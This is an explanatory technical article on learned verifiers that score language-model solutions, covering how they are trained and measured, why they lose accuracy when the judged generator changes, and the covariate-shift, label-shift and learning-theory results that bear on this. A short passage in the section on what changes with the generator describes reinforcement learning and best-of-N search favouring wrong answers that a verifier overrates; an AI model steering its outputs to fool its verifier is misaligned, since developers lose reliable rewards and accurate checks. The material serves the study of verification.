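# Learned verifiers judging models they were not trained on

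## What a learned verifier is and why its training data ages

A learned verifier is a model that predicts whether another model's answer to a problem, or a single step in that answer, is correct. It does this without access to the right answer, unlike a program that compares answers with a key. Researchers call the model being judged the generator. Both are usually large language models. Work on verifiers began with school mathematics and has since spread to code, science questions and robotics. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several answers and to supply the reward when they train a generator further.

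A learned verifier is trained on the outputs of particular generators. A year later, it may be scoring solutions from a stronger model, or from the same model after much more training. Researchers are increasingly running experiments to find out how much accuracy the verifier loses as a result, why, and what it takes to keep it current, but these questions remain open.

### How developers build a verifier

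The usual recipe goes back to Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They collected GSM8K, about 8,500 grade-school word problems, and fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on the training portion. For each training problem, they sampled 100 solutions from the generator and marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. For a new problem, they again sampled 100 solutions and returned the one with the highest score.

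Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, write down the loss that most verifiers of this type minimise. With $x$ for a problem, $y^+$ for a correct solution, $y^-$ for an incorrect one and $r_\theta$ for the verifier's score between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)}\left[\log r_\theta(x,y^+)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^-)}\left[\log\left(1-r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)\right].$$

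The loss falls as correct solutions score nearer to 1 and incorrect ones nearer to 0. The generator wrote every solution in both averages, although the formula does not include it. The verifier can therefore lower the loss by using any feature that separates this generator's correct solutions from its incorrect ones, including features that have nothing to do with mathematics.

Labels can come from checking the final answer, which is easy but marks a solution correct even when it reaches the right number by bad reasoning. Human annotators can label individual steps, but this costs far more. In a third method, which *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes as common, a language model continues from a given step several times, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. Such a label depends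 partly on the model that wrote the continuations. A stronger model might recover from a step that a weaker one could not, so the labels themselves can go out of date.

In the 2021 work none of this caused trouble, because the verifier ranked solutions from the same model that had supplied its training set. Cobbe and colleagues even started the verifier from the generator's own weights, reasoning that a better grasp of the generator's language could only help it score that generator's samples. Small verifiers worked surprisingly well on solutions from much larger generators, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifiers were often using coarse heuristics to tell a given generator's good solutions from its bad ones. If so, those heuristics may not carry over to another generator.

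### One problem, three verifiers

Zhang and colleagues give a GSM8K problem that is useful for comparing the main types. Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package and subscribes to Netflix for 10 dollars a month, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost 10 dollars each but are 20% off when bundled. How much does he save? The bundle costs 16 dollars, so streaming costs 26 and he saves 34. The solution under test uses 10 dollars as the combined price of Hulu and Disney Plus, overlooking the word "each". This gives 8 dollars for the bundle, 18 for streaming, and a wrong answer of 42.

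An outcome verifier takes the problem and the whole solution and returns one number. As a training example, this solution would be labeled only "incorrect", with no indication of where it went wrong. The outcome verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained scored it at 0.999, rating the answer 42 as almost certainly correct.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution. This solution has five steps: the price of cable, the price of Netflix, the price of the bundle, the streaming total and the saving. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, then labelled the steps before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. Under that rule the first two steps are correct and the last three are incorrect, even though 10 plus 8 is 18, because each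 label covers the whole solution up to that point.

Ranking whole solutions requires combining a PRM's step scores into one number, and the choice of rule can change the ranking. Suppose a PRM scores Tim's five steps at 0.99, 0.98, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.20 (invented figures). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply the step probabilities, which gives about 0.004. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) averages them, which gives 0.49. The PRM found the mistake in both cases, but under averaging the solution could still outrank a correct one with middling step scores.

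A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. On Tim's problem, the one in Zhang and colleagues' paper recomputed the bundle at 16 dollars, marked the third step as incorrect and ended with "No". Its score was 0.0015, which is the probability the model assigned to the word "Yes" as its verdict, averaged over 32 separately sampled pieces of reasoning. This is one example, chosen by the researchers who proposed the method. Training such a verifier requires written checks as well as labels. For the mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues had another language model write the checks using a worked solution, which the verifier never received.

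These types overlap because "outcome" and "process" describe what gets a score, while "generative" and "discriminative" describe the form of the output. *ScalePRM* (2025), for instance, trains language models in three text formats: a bare yes or no on the final answer, a verdict on every step, and a written rationale before every step's verdict. Two related kinds of judge also recur in the literature. A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model that is instructed to check an answer but not specially trained for the task. A pairwise judge receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one.

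### Two uses, and why the generator changes in each

Cobbe and colleagues intended their verifier to choose the best of N candidates. The generator produces N solutions, the verifier scores them, and the top scorer becomes the answer. The generator doesn't have to be the one that supplied the verifier's training data, so a team can upgrade the generator and keep the old verifier. It has good reason to, since labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues' public dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions, all from a single model that they had fine-tuned from GPT-4. A PRM trained on that dataset and applied to another model therefore starts with a mismatch between the solutions it learned from and the ones it scores. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats it as normal for a judge to face a steady stream of new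 generators.

In reinforcement learning, the verifier's score serves as the reward. Training deliberately changes the generator, called the policy in this setting, by making high-scoring answers more likely. An outcome verifier gives one reward at the end of an answer, while a PRM can give one after every step. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how the policy drifts away from the training data of reward models, which are similar to verifiers but learn human preferences instead of correctness. Developers fit the reward model to replies from the initial policy. With each update, the policy's replies resemble those examples less, and the reward model becomes less accurate on them even as its scores keep rising. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the policy's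 distribution over replies moves away from the starting model's, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

A developer can also retrain the verifier along the way. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues retrained their reward model after every round in some runs and kept it fixed in others. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as a loop in which developers generate data, train a PRM, use it to improve the policy and collect new data from the improved policy. Practical limits determine how many times they can repeat the loop.

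### On-policy and off-policy data

Verifier training examples are on-policy if they come from the current version of the model that the verifier will judge. They are off-policy if they come from an earlier version or a different model. The label depends on the model as well as the data, so examples that were on-policy when reinforcement learning began become off-policy as the model changes during training. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026), a robotics paper, uses the terms this way. It trains two robot policies on different sets of human demonstrations, trains verifiers on each policy's attempts, and describes the verifiers as off-policy with respect to one another.

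On-policy data need not be a representative sample of what the generator produces, because researchers can choose which of its solutions to use. Lightman and colleagues drew solutions from a fixed generator but deliberately showed annotators ones that reached a wrong answer and still scored well under their best PRM at the time, because labeling obvious mistakes would do little to improve it. Zhang and colleagues also used a fixed generator and always trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.

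"On-policy" can also describe the verifier's own training. Developers can train a generative verifier by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and this training is on-policy if the verdicts it learns from come from its own current version. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of verifiers for code, uses the term in this sense when it examines whether on-policy learning is essential. A verifier could be on-policy in this sense and still have learned entirely from the solutions of an outdated generator.

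### Measuring a verifier

The standard measures start from a count of four outcomes. Suppose a generator writes 100 solutions, 60 of them correct, and a verifier accepts or rejects each one:

| | Correct solutions (60) | Incorrect solutions (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 54 | 12 |
| Verifier rejects | 6 | 28 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, here 54 out of 60, or 0.90. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects, here 28 out of 40, or 0.70. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both, along with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two, or 0.80. Ordinary accuracy, here 82 correct verdicts out of 100, is a poor basis for comparing generators of different strength because it changes with the share of correct solutions even when TPR and TNR stay the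 same.

For a verifier that outputs a score, TPR and TNR also depend on the user's threshold for accepting an answer. Best-of-N selection uses no threshold and depends only on the order of the scores among candidates for the same problem, so a verifier whose scores have all risen by a similar amount could have a very low TNR and still choose well. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores may matter as well as their order.

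### What changes when the generator changes

The simplest change is in the base rate, the share of answers that are correct. A stronger generator gets more problems right, but its correct and incorrect solutions might each look the same as before.

Errors can also become harder to detect. In one problem from Cobbe and colleagues' appendix, Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. One model solution concludes that Jeff gets 400 dollars, more than there was to share. In a solution that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, the generator sets up the equation of a line correctly but makes a mistake when simplifying it, getting a constant term of −23/2 instead of −13. A verifier can catch the first error with common sense but has to redo the algebra to catch the second. If newer generators make mostly errors of the second kind, a verifier's TNR will fall even if its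 training data is up to date.

A verifier may also learn to depend on the style of its training text, even if nobody intended this. Singh and colleagues list style, the quirks of model families and content that depends on capability among the things that define a distribution of responses. Cobbe and colleagues' generator wrote its arithmetic inside double angle brackets so that a calculator could fill in the results, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to put each step on a new line. A verifier that learned from such text could misjudge an ordinary solution from a model that formats its work differently.

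The remaining change occurs when the verifier itself shapes the outputs. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, including wrong answers that the verifier overrates. Training selects these errors for getting past this particular verifier, which doesn't happen when someone merely swaps in a new generator. Best-of-N selection does something similar on a smaller scale without altering the generator. Cobbe and colleagues worried that searching through enough candidates would turn up adversarial solutions, wrong ones with high scores.

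These changes tend to occur together. A newer model is usually more accurate, makes subtler mistakes and writes differently, and a policy in training may do all of that while also drifting towards outputs its verifier misjudges. A drop in verifier accuracy from the old generator to the new one can therefore have several causes, with different remedies. Reporting TPR and TNR separately removes the direct effect of the base rate. Rewriting solutions in another style while keeping their reasoning and mistakes isolates the effect of style. To separate unfamiliar errors from hard ones, researchers can train a second verifier on the new generator's outputs and run both on the same test set. If the new verifier does no better than the old one, the errors are probably just hard to detect, and more recent data of the same kind will not help much. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers can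 compare two policies trained from the same starting point, one against the verifier and the other against an exact check of the answer.

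## What theory says about judging a new generator

Whether a solution is correct depends on the problem and the solution's content, not on which model wrote it. A new generator therefore changes how often each solution appears, but not its label. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the rule linking an input to its label stays the same. Step labels that come from having a model continue the solution are an exception. Label shift, in which only the base rate changes, is a separate assumption.

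Covariate shift is harmless when the family of models includes one that assigns the true probability to every label at every input. Tian (2024) gives the argument in *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes. At any single input, the expected log loss of any other model exceeds the true model's by a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is never negative. The true model therefore has the lowest loss at each input, and so under every mix of inputs. By the same reasoning, a verifier from a family that could represent correctness exactly would carry over to a new generator without adjustment, as long as the training solutions were varied enough to single out the exact rule.

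Real verifiers probably meet neither condition. The family may be unable to express correctness exactly, and the old generator's solutions may not distinguish the true rule from a shortcut that gives nearly the same verdicts on them.

### How a feature stops predicting correctness

A toy case with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose solutions differ in only two ways, whether the algebra is valid and whether the layout is tidy, and that a solution is correct exactly when its algebra is valid. Two generators each write 100 solutions:

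| | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy, valid algebra | 45 | 54 |
| Tidy, invalid algebra | 5 | 36 |
| Untidy, valid algebra | 10 | 6 |
| Untidy, invalid algebra | 40 | 4 |

A verifier that has access only to the layout does best on the old generator by accepting tidy solutions. It classifies 85 of the 100 solutions correctly, with a TPR of 0.82 and a TNR of 0.89. On the new generator, the same verifier classifies 58 correctly. Its TPR rises to 0.90, but its TNR falls to 0.10 because it accepts 36 of the 40 incorrect solutions.

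No solution changed its label between the two columns, but 90% of the old generator's tidy solutions were correct, against 60% of the new one's. This is pure covariate shift for someone who can read the whole solution, but for a verifier that sees only the layout, the rule linking its input to the label has changed. A verifier that checked the algebra would score 100 on both generators. Trained verifiers presumably rely partly on layout and partly on algebra, and training on the old data does little to push them towards the algebra, because tidiness alone gives the right answer 85% of the time.

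### Reweighting the old examples

The classic correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, which the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000) analysed in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Write $p(y|x)$ for the probability that the old generator writes solution $y$ to problem $x$, $q(y|x)$ for the new generator's probability, and $\ell$ for the verifier's loss. Then

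$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ell(x,y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)}\,\ell(x,y)\right].$$

The left side is the loss on the new generator, which the developer wants to minimise but has no labels for. The right side uses only labelled solutions from the old generator, with the loss on each multiplied by a weight $w = q/p$. Solutions that the new generator writes more often than the old one count for more. The identity holds only if the old generator could have written anything the new one writes.

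In the toy case, the weights are 1.2 for tidy valid solutions, 7.2 for tidy invalid ones, 0.6 for untidy valid ones and 0.1 for untidy invalid ones. A verifier that uses only layout, trained with these weights, would learn that tidy and untidy solutions are each correct 60% of the time. That estimate is accurate for the new generator, but it can't help choose between two of its solutions because weighting gives the verifier no information beyond layout.

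Weighting also reduces precision. Five tidy invalid solutions now carry 36% of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on them. The usual summary is the effective sample size, the number of unweighted examples that would give about the same precision. As a fraction of the real sample it is roughly $1/\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$, or 0.30 here, so 1,000 labelled solutions give about the same precision as 300 unweighted ones.

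In most applications $p$ and $q$ are unknown, and the hard part is estimating their ratio. With language models, anyone with access to both can compute the probability of a solution exactly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But the ratios between the two models' token probabilities also multiply, so small differences add up over a long solution. Suppose the KL divergence between the two generators is 0.05 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). This means that, on average, the new generator gives each token it writes about 5% more probability than the old generator would. Over a 500-token solution, the divergence adds up to 25 nats.

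The logarithm of the weight is a sum of 500 small terms, so a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$ is a reasonable approximation. The weights must average 1 under the old generator, so the log weight has mean $-\sigma^2/2$ there, and the KL divergence is $\sigma^2/2$. Setting this equal to 25 gives $\sigma^2 = 50$. For log-normal weights $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2] = e^{\sigma^2}$, so the effective fraction of the sample is $e^{-50}$, or about 2 in $10^{22}$. In any data set a developer could collect, one or two solutions would have nearly all the weight.

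Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a smaller count in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. They prove that, in a fairly general setting, a sample of about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is both necessary and sufficient for accurate estimates. In this example that is $e^{25}$, or 72 billion solutions. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on estimating rare events, explains that the two counts differ because an analysis based on second moments is sensitive to rare, very large weights, so its count can exceed $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ by any margin. Both counts are impractically large. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the 75,000 solutions in PRM800K, about $e^{11}$, would cover a divergence of 11 nats, or 0.022 nats per token over 500 tokens.

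These sample sizes guard against unfavourable cases. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives such conditions for whole classes of functions and gives examples of functions on which a smaller sample fails badly. The loss of a particular verifier might be easier to estimate. The paper also suggests shrinking the divergence by moving from one distribution to the other through intermediate stages. This could help with a policy in training, whose successive versions are close together, but less with a switch to an unrelated model.

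One might also compute the weights only from the features the verifier uses, since most of the 25 nats probably reflects wording that has no bearing on correctness. In the toy case this gives weights of 1.8 for tidy solutions and 0.2 for untidy ones, and the effective sample rises to 61%. But these weights don't change the mix of correct and incorrect solutions within the tidy group, so the verifier still learns that 90% of tidy solutions are correct and still gets only 58 of the new generator's solutions right. Weighting on a few features instead of the full text therefore brings the variance down from an unworkable level to a manageable one, but the covariate shift assumption no longer holds.

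### A bound on the new error

Another line of theory drops the attempt to correct the error and asks how large it can get. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, had in mind cases such as a spam filter built from one group's email and then given to a new user. They don't assume that the labelling rule is identical in both places, only that some classifier does well in both, which suits a verifier with limited features. For any verifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$, their bound is

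$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{old}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(h)$ is the verifier's error rate on the old generator's solutions, which developers can measure on held-out labelled data.

The term $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of verifiers in the class, between how often the pair disagrees on the old generator's solutions and how often it disagrees on the new generator's. Computing it requires no correctness labels. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate divergences of this kind by training a classifier to guess which source each example came from, with lower error indicating a larger divergence.

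The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on old and new solutions that any single verifier in the class can achieve. If $\lambda$ is large, no verifier in the class judges both generators well, and training on the old generator's solutions alone can't be expected to work. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels on the new generator's solutions, which the developer was hoping to avoid collecting.

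In the toy case, a verifier that sees only the layout can accept tidy solutions, accept untidy ones, accept everything or reject everything. Accepting tidy solutions gives an error of 0.15 on old solutions. The divergence term is 0.40, since 50% of old solutions and 90% of new ones are tidy. Accepting tidy solutions also gives the lowest combined error, 0.15 on old solutions plus 0.42 on new ones, so $\lambda$ is 0.57. The bound is therefore 1.12, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the class also includes a verifier that checks the algebra, $\lambda$ drops to zero and the bound on the layout verifier becomes 0.55, against an actual error of 0.42. The same divergence term applies to every verifier in the class, so the bound for the one that checks the algebra is 0.40, although its actual error is zero.

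The bound is less useful for a large neural verifier. A rich class probably contains a verifier that is good on both generators, so $\lambda$ is small. But it probably also contains two verifiers that disagree on almost everything the new generator writes and almost nothing the old one writes, which makes the divergence term close to 1 and the bound uninformative. Restricting the class lowers the divergence but raises $\lambda$. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term, which depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of only 1,000 and 75,000 solutions from each generator, this term is about 2.3.

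The bound is of little use for predicting a drop in accuracy because it is only an upper limit on error, which is compatible with both a large drop and no change. It also covers total error, so it would not show that the toy verifier's TPR improved while its TNR fell sharply. It is more useful as a list of things to check: whether the verifier was good to begin with, whether the new solutions differ in ways the verifier can detect, and whether any one verifier of this type could judge both generators well.

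The theory also covers the case where a developer has a few labels from the new generator. Ben-David and colleagues analyse training that minimises $\alpha$ times the error on the new data plus $(1-\alpha)$ times the error on the old data. This weighted error differs from the true error on the new generator by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda)$, a bound that shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. But a larger $\alpha$ also makes the error estimate noisier, because the new sample is small. On a sentiment classification task, they found that intermediate values of $\alpha$ beat using only old data, only new data or an equal weighting of all examples.

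### Guarantees for verifiers of reasoning steps

The theory so far applies to any classifier, but Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) treat verifiers specifically in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifier takes a problem and a partial solution and answers yes or no depending on whether it judges the latest step to be a legitimate inference. When run on every prefix of a solution, it either accepts the solution or locates the first step it judges faulty. They assume that the class $H$ the learner searches contains a perfect verifier.

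In their simplest model, problems and solutions come from one fixed distribution, and each training solution has a label giving its first faulty step, if any. The learner picks any verifier that makes no mistake on the training set. A verifier with an error rate of at least $\epsilon$ survives $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, and adding this up over all the verifiers in $H$ shows that

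$$m = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples are enough to have an error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For a million candidate verifiers, an error of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, that is about 370 labelled solutions.

This guarantee covers only solutions from the training distribution, and using the verifier can lead a model to produce solutions outside it. If a model learns that its fourth step is faulty, the natural response is to replace that step and try again until the verifier accepts. Balcan and colleagues point out that the revised solutions no longer come from the distribution the verifier trained on, and that the verifier gets many chances to be wrong. The repeated chances are a problem even without a distribution shift. If a verifier rejects 95% of incorrect solutions and a generator that can't solve the problem submits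 20 independent attempts, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 64%.

Their stronger model, which they call trustable verification, requires that for most problems the verifier reject every faulty solution, no matter who wrote it or how. The problems must still come from a fixed distribution, but the guarantee holds for any generator.

When each problem has only a few correct solutions and a "gold standard" reasoner can list them all, the number of training problems needed is the same as before, about 370 in the example, but each problem needs more data. The learner arranges the correct solutions in a tree and, at every point in the tree, adds a negative example for every possible wrong next step. The set of possible steps has to be finite, but it can be enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and steps of three tokens, there are more than 100 trillion possible steps.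 The resulting verifier also rejects valid solutions that the gold standard reasoner didn't list. Balcan and colleagues show that when each problem has only one listed solution and there are few possible steps, learning such a verifier is equivalent to learning to solve the problem, since one could find the solution by trying each possible next step until the verifier accepts one.

Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions. If the learner sees only one random correct solution per problem, the algorithm accepts a solution only when every verifier still consistent with the data accepts it. It never accepts a faulty solution, but the number of examples it needs grows with $|H|$ instead of its logarithm. For the same million verifiers, the formula gives about 140 million examples if the algorithm must accept 90% of correct solutions on 95% of problems.

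Balcan and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable in general. Suppose each verifier in a class rejects its own separate block of solutions and accepts the rest, and only one verifier is right. Each correct example rules out only the verifier that rejects it, so the learner needs examples from most of the blocks before it knows which block is incorrect. Structure in the class can remove the problem. If verifiers differ only in which of $n$ axioms they allow, there are $2^n$ of them, but a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough. Nobody knows whether neural verifiers are more like the first class or the second.

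### DAgger and the states a learner reaches

Robotics researchers had run into the same feedback loop earlier. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert, such as a driver. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) observe in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the program's own actions determine what it sees next. Suppose it errs with probability $\epsilon$ in situations that the expert visits. One error may put it in a situation that the expert never got into and its training didn't cover, and it may then keep making mistakes until the end. An error can happen at any of $T$ steps and lead to up to $T$ more, so the expected number of extra mistakes can reach $T^2\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is as many as 10 extra mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

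The proposed remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The program first learns from the expert's demonstrations. It then acts on its own while the expert records the right action for each situation the program reaches. The developers retrain it on all the data collected so far and repeat the process. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the resulting programs has an extra cost of at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. $\epsilon_N$ is the average loss of the best single program, judged in hindsight on all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When mistakes are easy to recover from, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, but when a single mistake is fatal, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

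The analogy with verifiers is close when a generator responds to the verdicts, as in step-by-step search or reinforcement learning. A wrong verdict then leads the generator to write text it otherwise wouldn't have. The analogy is weaker when a verifier only scores finished solutions from a new model, because its mistakes don't affect the next solution and so don't compound. Collecting labels on the current generator's output still makes sense in that case, but for reasons other than the $T^2$ argument.

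### Learning while the generator responds

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to verifiers and assumes no distribution over solutions. Problems and solutions arrive one at a time, in any order, even one chosen by an adversary. The verifier names the first faulty step or accepts the whole solution, and then an expert reveals the correct verdict. The analysis counts soundness mistakes, where the verifier accepts a faulty step, and completeness mistakes, where it rejects a correct one.

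If soundness and completeness mistakes count equally, the learner can do well by taking a majority vote of the verifiers that have been right so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so a learner starting with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes. For some classes of that size, a learner that never accepts a faulty step can be forced into 999,999 completeness mistakes. Allowing one soundness mistake lowers the limit on completeness mistakes to about 1,400 for any class of a million verifiers. *Verify to Amplify* defines the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which gives the exact best trade-off between the two kinds of mistake for any class.

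These limits don't depend on where the solutions come from, so they hold however many times the generator changes. But they cap only the total number of mistakes, so all 19 could fall in the week after a new model arrives. They also hold only if the expert keeps checking the verdicts and the class contains a perfect verifier. The paper lists noisy feedback and imperfect classes as open problems, along with efficient computation, since its algorithms may be too slow to run.

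A second result shows how to use such a verifier to build a better generator. It assumes that on a share $\gamma$ of problems, after any correct partial solution, at least one generator in a given set produces a correct next step with probability at least $\alpha$. At each step, the combined system samples candidates and keeps the first one the verifier accepts. It answers "I don't know" if none passes after about $\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{NL}{\delta}$ rounds, where $N$ is the number of generators, $L$ the number of steps and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. For example, a single generator that gets each step right 20% of the time could solve a ten-step problem as rarely as once in 10 million attempts. With $\delta$ at 1%, the system allows 35 tries per step, or at most 350 in all, which gives at least a 99% chance of a correct solution if the verifier makes no mistakes.

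Training uses the same loop, with an expert labelling the candidate steps, so a single training problem in this example could take 350 labels. The theorem then bounds the probability of a wrong answer by $\epsilon_s$ and the probability of "I don't know" by $(1-\gamma)+\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s+\delta$, where $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_c$ reflect the verifier's soundness and completeness mistakes and shrink with more training problems. The generators' outputs may depend on the verifier's verdicts, but the generators must be the same in training and in use. If a developer replaces them, these bounds no longer apply, and the verifier has to resume training on expert labels.

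The paper also proves that training a verifier inside the loop can work better than behaviour cloning, in which the verifier learns from recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier. The proof uses a generator that, after a wrong rejection, proposes one particular faulty step half the time. The recordings contain no wrong rejections, so that step almost never appears in them. With $m$ recordings and a class of VC dimension $d$, a verifier trained by behaviour cloning either rejects correct steps at a constant rate, however much data it has, or accepts faulty ones at a rate of at least order $d/m$. Training inside the loop reduces the rate of accepted faults to about $1/m$, with wrong rejections at about $d/m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

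This generator was built to make the point, and a wrong rejection may not have such clear-cut consequences with real ones. *Verify to Amplify* cites a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that, under suitable assumptions, behaviour cloning can match interactive methods when all errors count the same. The advantage the paper proves is in which kinds of errors remain. This matters most when accepting a mistake is much worse for the developer than rejecting a correct step, which the generator can often try again.

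## What happens when the judged model gets more answers right

Under label shift, a new generator differs from the old one only in how often its solutions are correct. If $x$ is a problem together with a solution and $y$ is its label, then $p(y)$ changes while $p(x|y)$ stays fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a model trained in August to diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have it. By January many more patients have it, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

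Pure label shift assumes that the share of correct solutions changes while correct and incorrect solutions each look the same as before. This suits medical diagnosis, where a disease causes its symptoms. It is an idealisation for verifiers because the text of a solution determines whether the answer is correct. A model gets more answers right by writing different text, and there is no strong reason why its remaining mistakes should resemble the old ones. The assumption is still useful because its effects follow from arithmetic alone, so any other change a developer observes must have another cause.

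Label shift also makes importance weighting practical. The weight on an old solution depends only on its label, which avoids the enormous weights that come from comparing long texts token by token. If the base rate rises from 30% to 90%, each old correct solution gets a weight of 3 and each incorrect one a weight of 1/7. The effective sample size is then 37% of the actual one.

### One verifier at two base rates

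Suppose a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8 judges 1,000 answers from a generator that gets 30% of answers right and 1,000 from one that gets 90% right. Under label shift, the verifier's TPR and TNR are the same for both generators.

| | Base rate 30% | Base rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 270 | 810 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 140 | 20 |
| Correct, rejected | 30 | 90 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 560 | 80 |
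| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 66% | 98% |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 5% | 53% |
| Accuracy of the verifier | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 0.30 | 0.90 |

With the stronger generator, the verifier's acceptances are much more reliable, but its rejections are almost worthless. A rejected answer from the weaker generator is almost certainly wrong, while one from the stronger generator is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who discards the stronger generator's rejected answers loses 90 correct answers and removes 80 incorrect ones. That may still be worthwhile if generating new answers takes little compute.

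The verifier's accuracy rises from 0.83 to 0.89, which looks like an improvement, but a rule that accepts everything would score 0.90. Accepting everything is more accurate whenever the verifier wrongly rejects more answers than it rightly rejects, which happens above a base rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{TNR}}{\mathrm{TNR} + 1 - \mathrm{TPR}},$$

or 89% here. Balanced accuracy is 0.85 in both columns.

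The base rate has less effect when the verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, considers errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct. With such errors, a correct answer earns an average reward of TPR and an incorrect one earns 1 − TNR. Common training algorithms subtract the average reward of a group of answers to the same problem, so what remains is the difference between these two rewards, TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.7 at both base rates. The base rate still has an indirect effect, because a group in which every answer gets the same reward provides no gradient. If each answer in a group of eight is correct with the probability given by the base rate, every answer gets the same reward in about 2% of groups at a base rate of 30% and 23% at 90%.

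### Correcting a score for a new base rate

When a verifier outputs a probability, the developer can adjust it for the new base rate without any retraining. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is correct, given the verifier's output $z$, are

$$\frac{p(\text{correct}|z)}{p(\text{incorrect}|z)} = \frac{p(z|\text{correct})}{p(z|\text{incorrect})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. Label shift leaves the first factor on the right alone. In the table, an acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 and a rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, for both generators. Moving from an old base rate $\pi$ to a new one $\pi'$ therefore multiplies the odds of every score by the same number:

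$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

When the base rate rises from 30% to 90%, the odds of a correct answer rise from 3/7 to 9, a factor of 21. A score of 0.2 has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these by 21 gives odds of 5.25, or a corrected score of 0.84.

The old base rate in this formula is the share of correct examples in the verifier's training data, which may differ from the old generator's success rate. If the developers trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, the multiplier for a generator that answers correctly 90% of the time is 9. The formula also requires the original scores to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 20% of answers scored 0.2 were correct under the training conditions.

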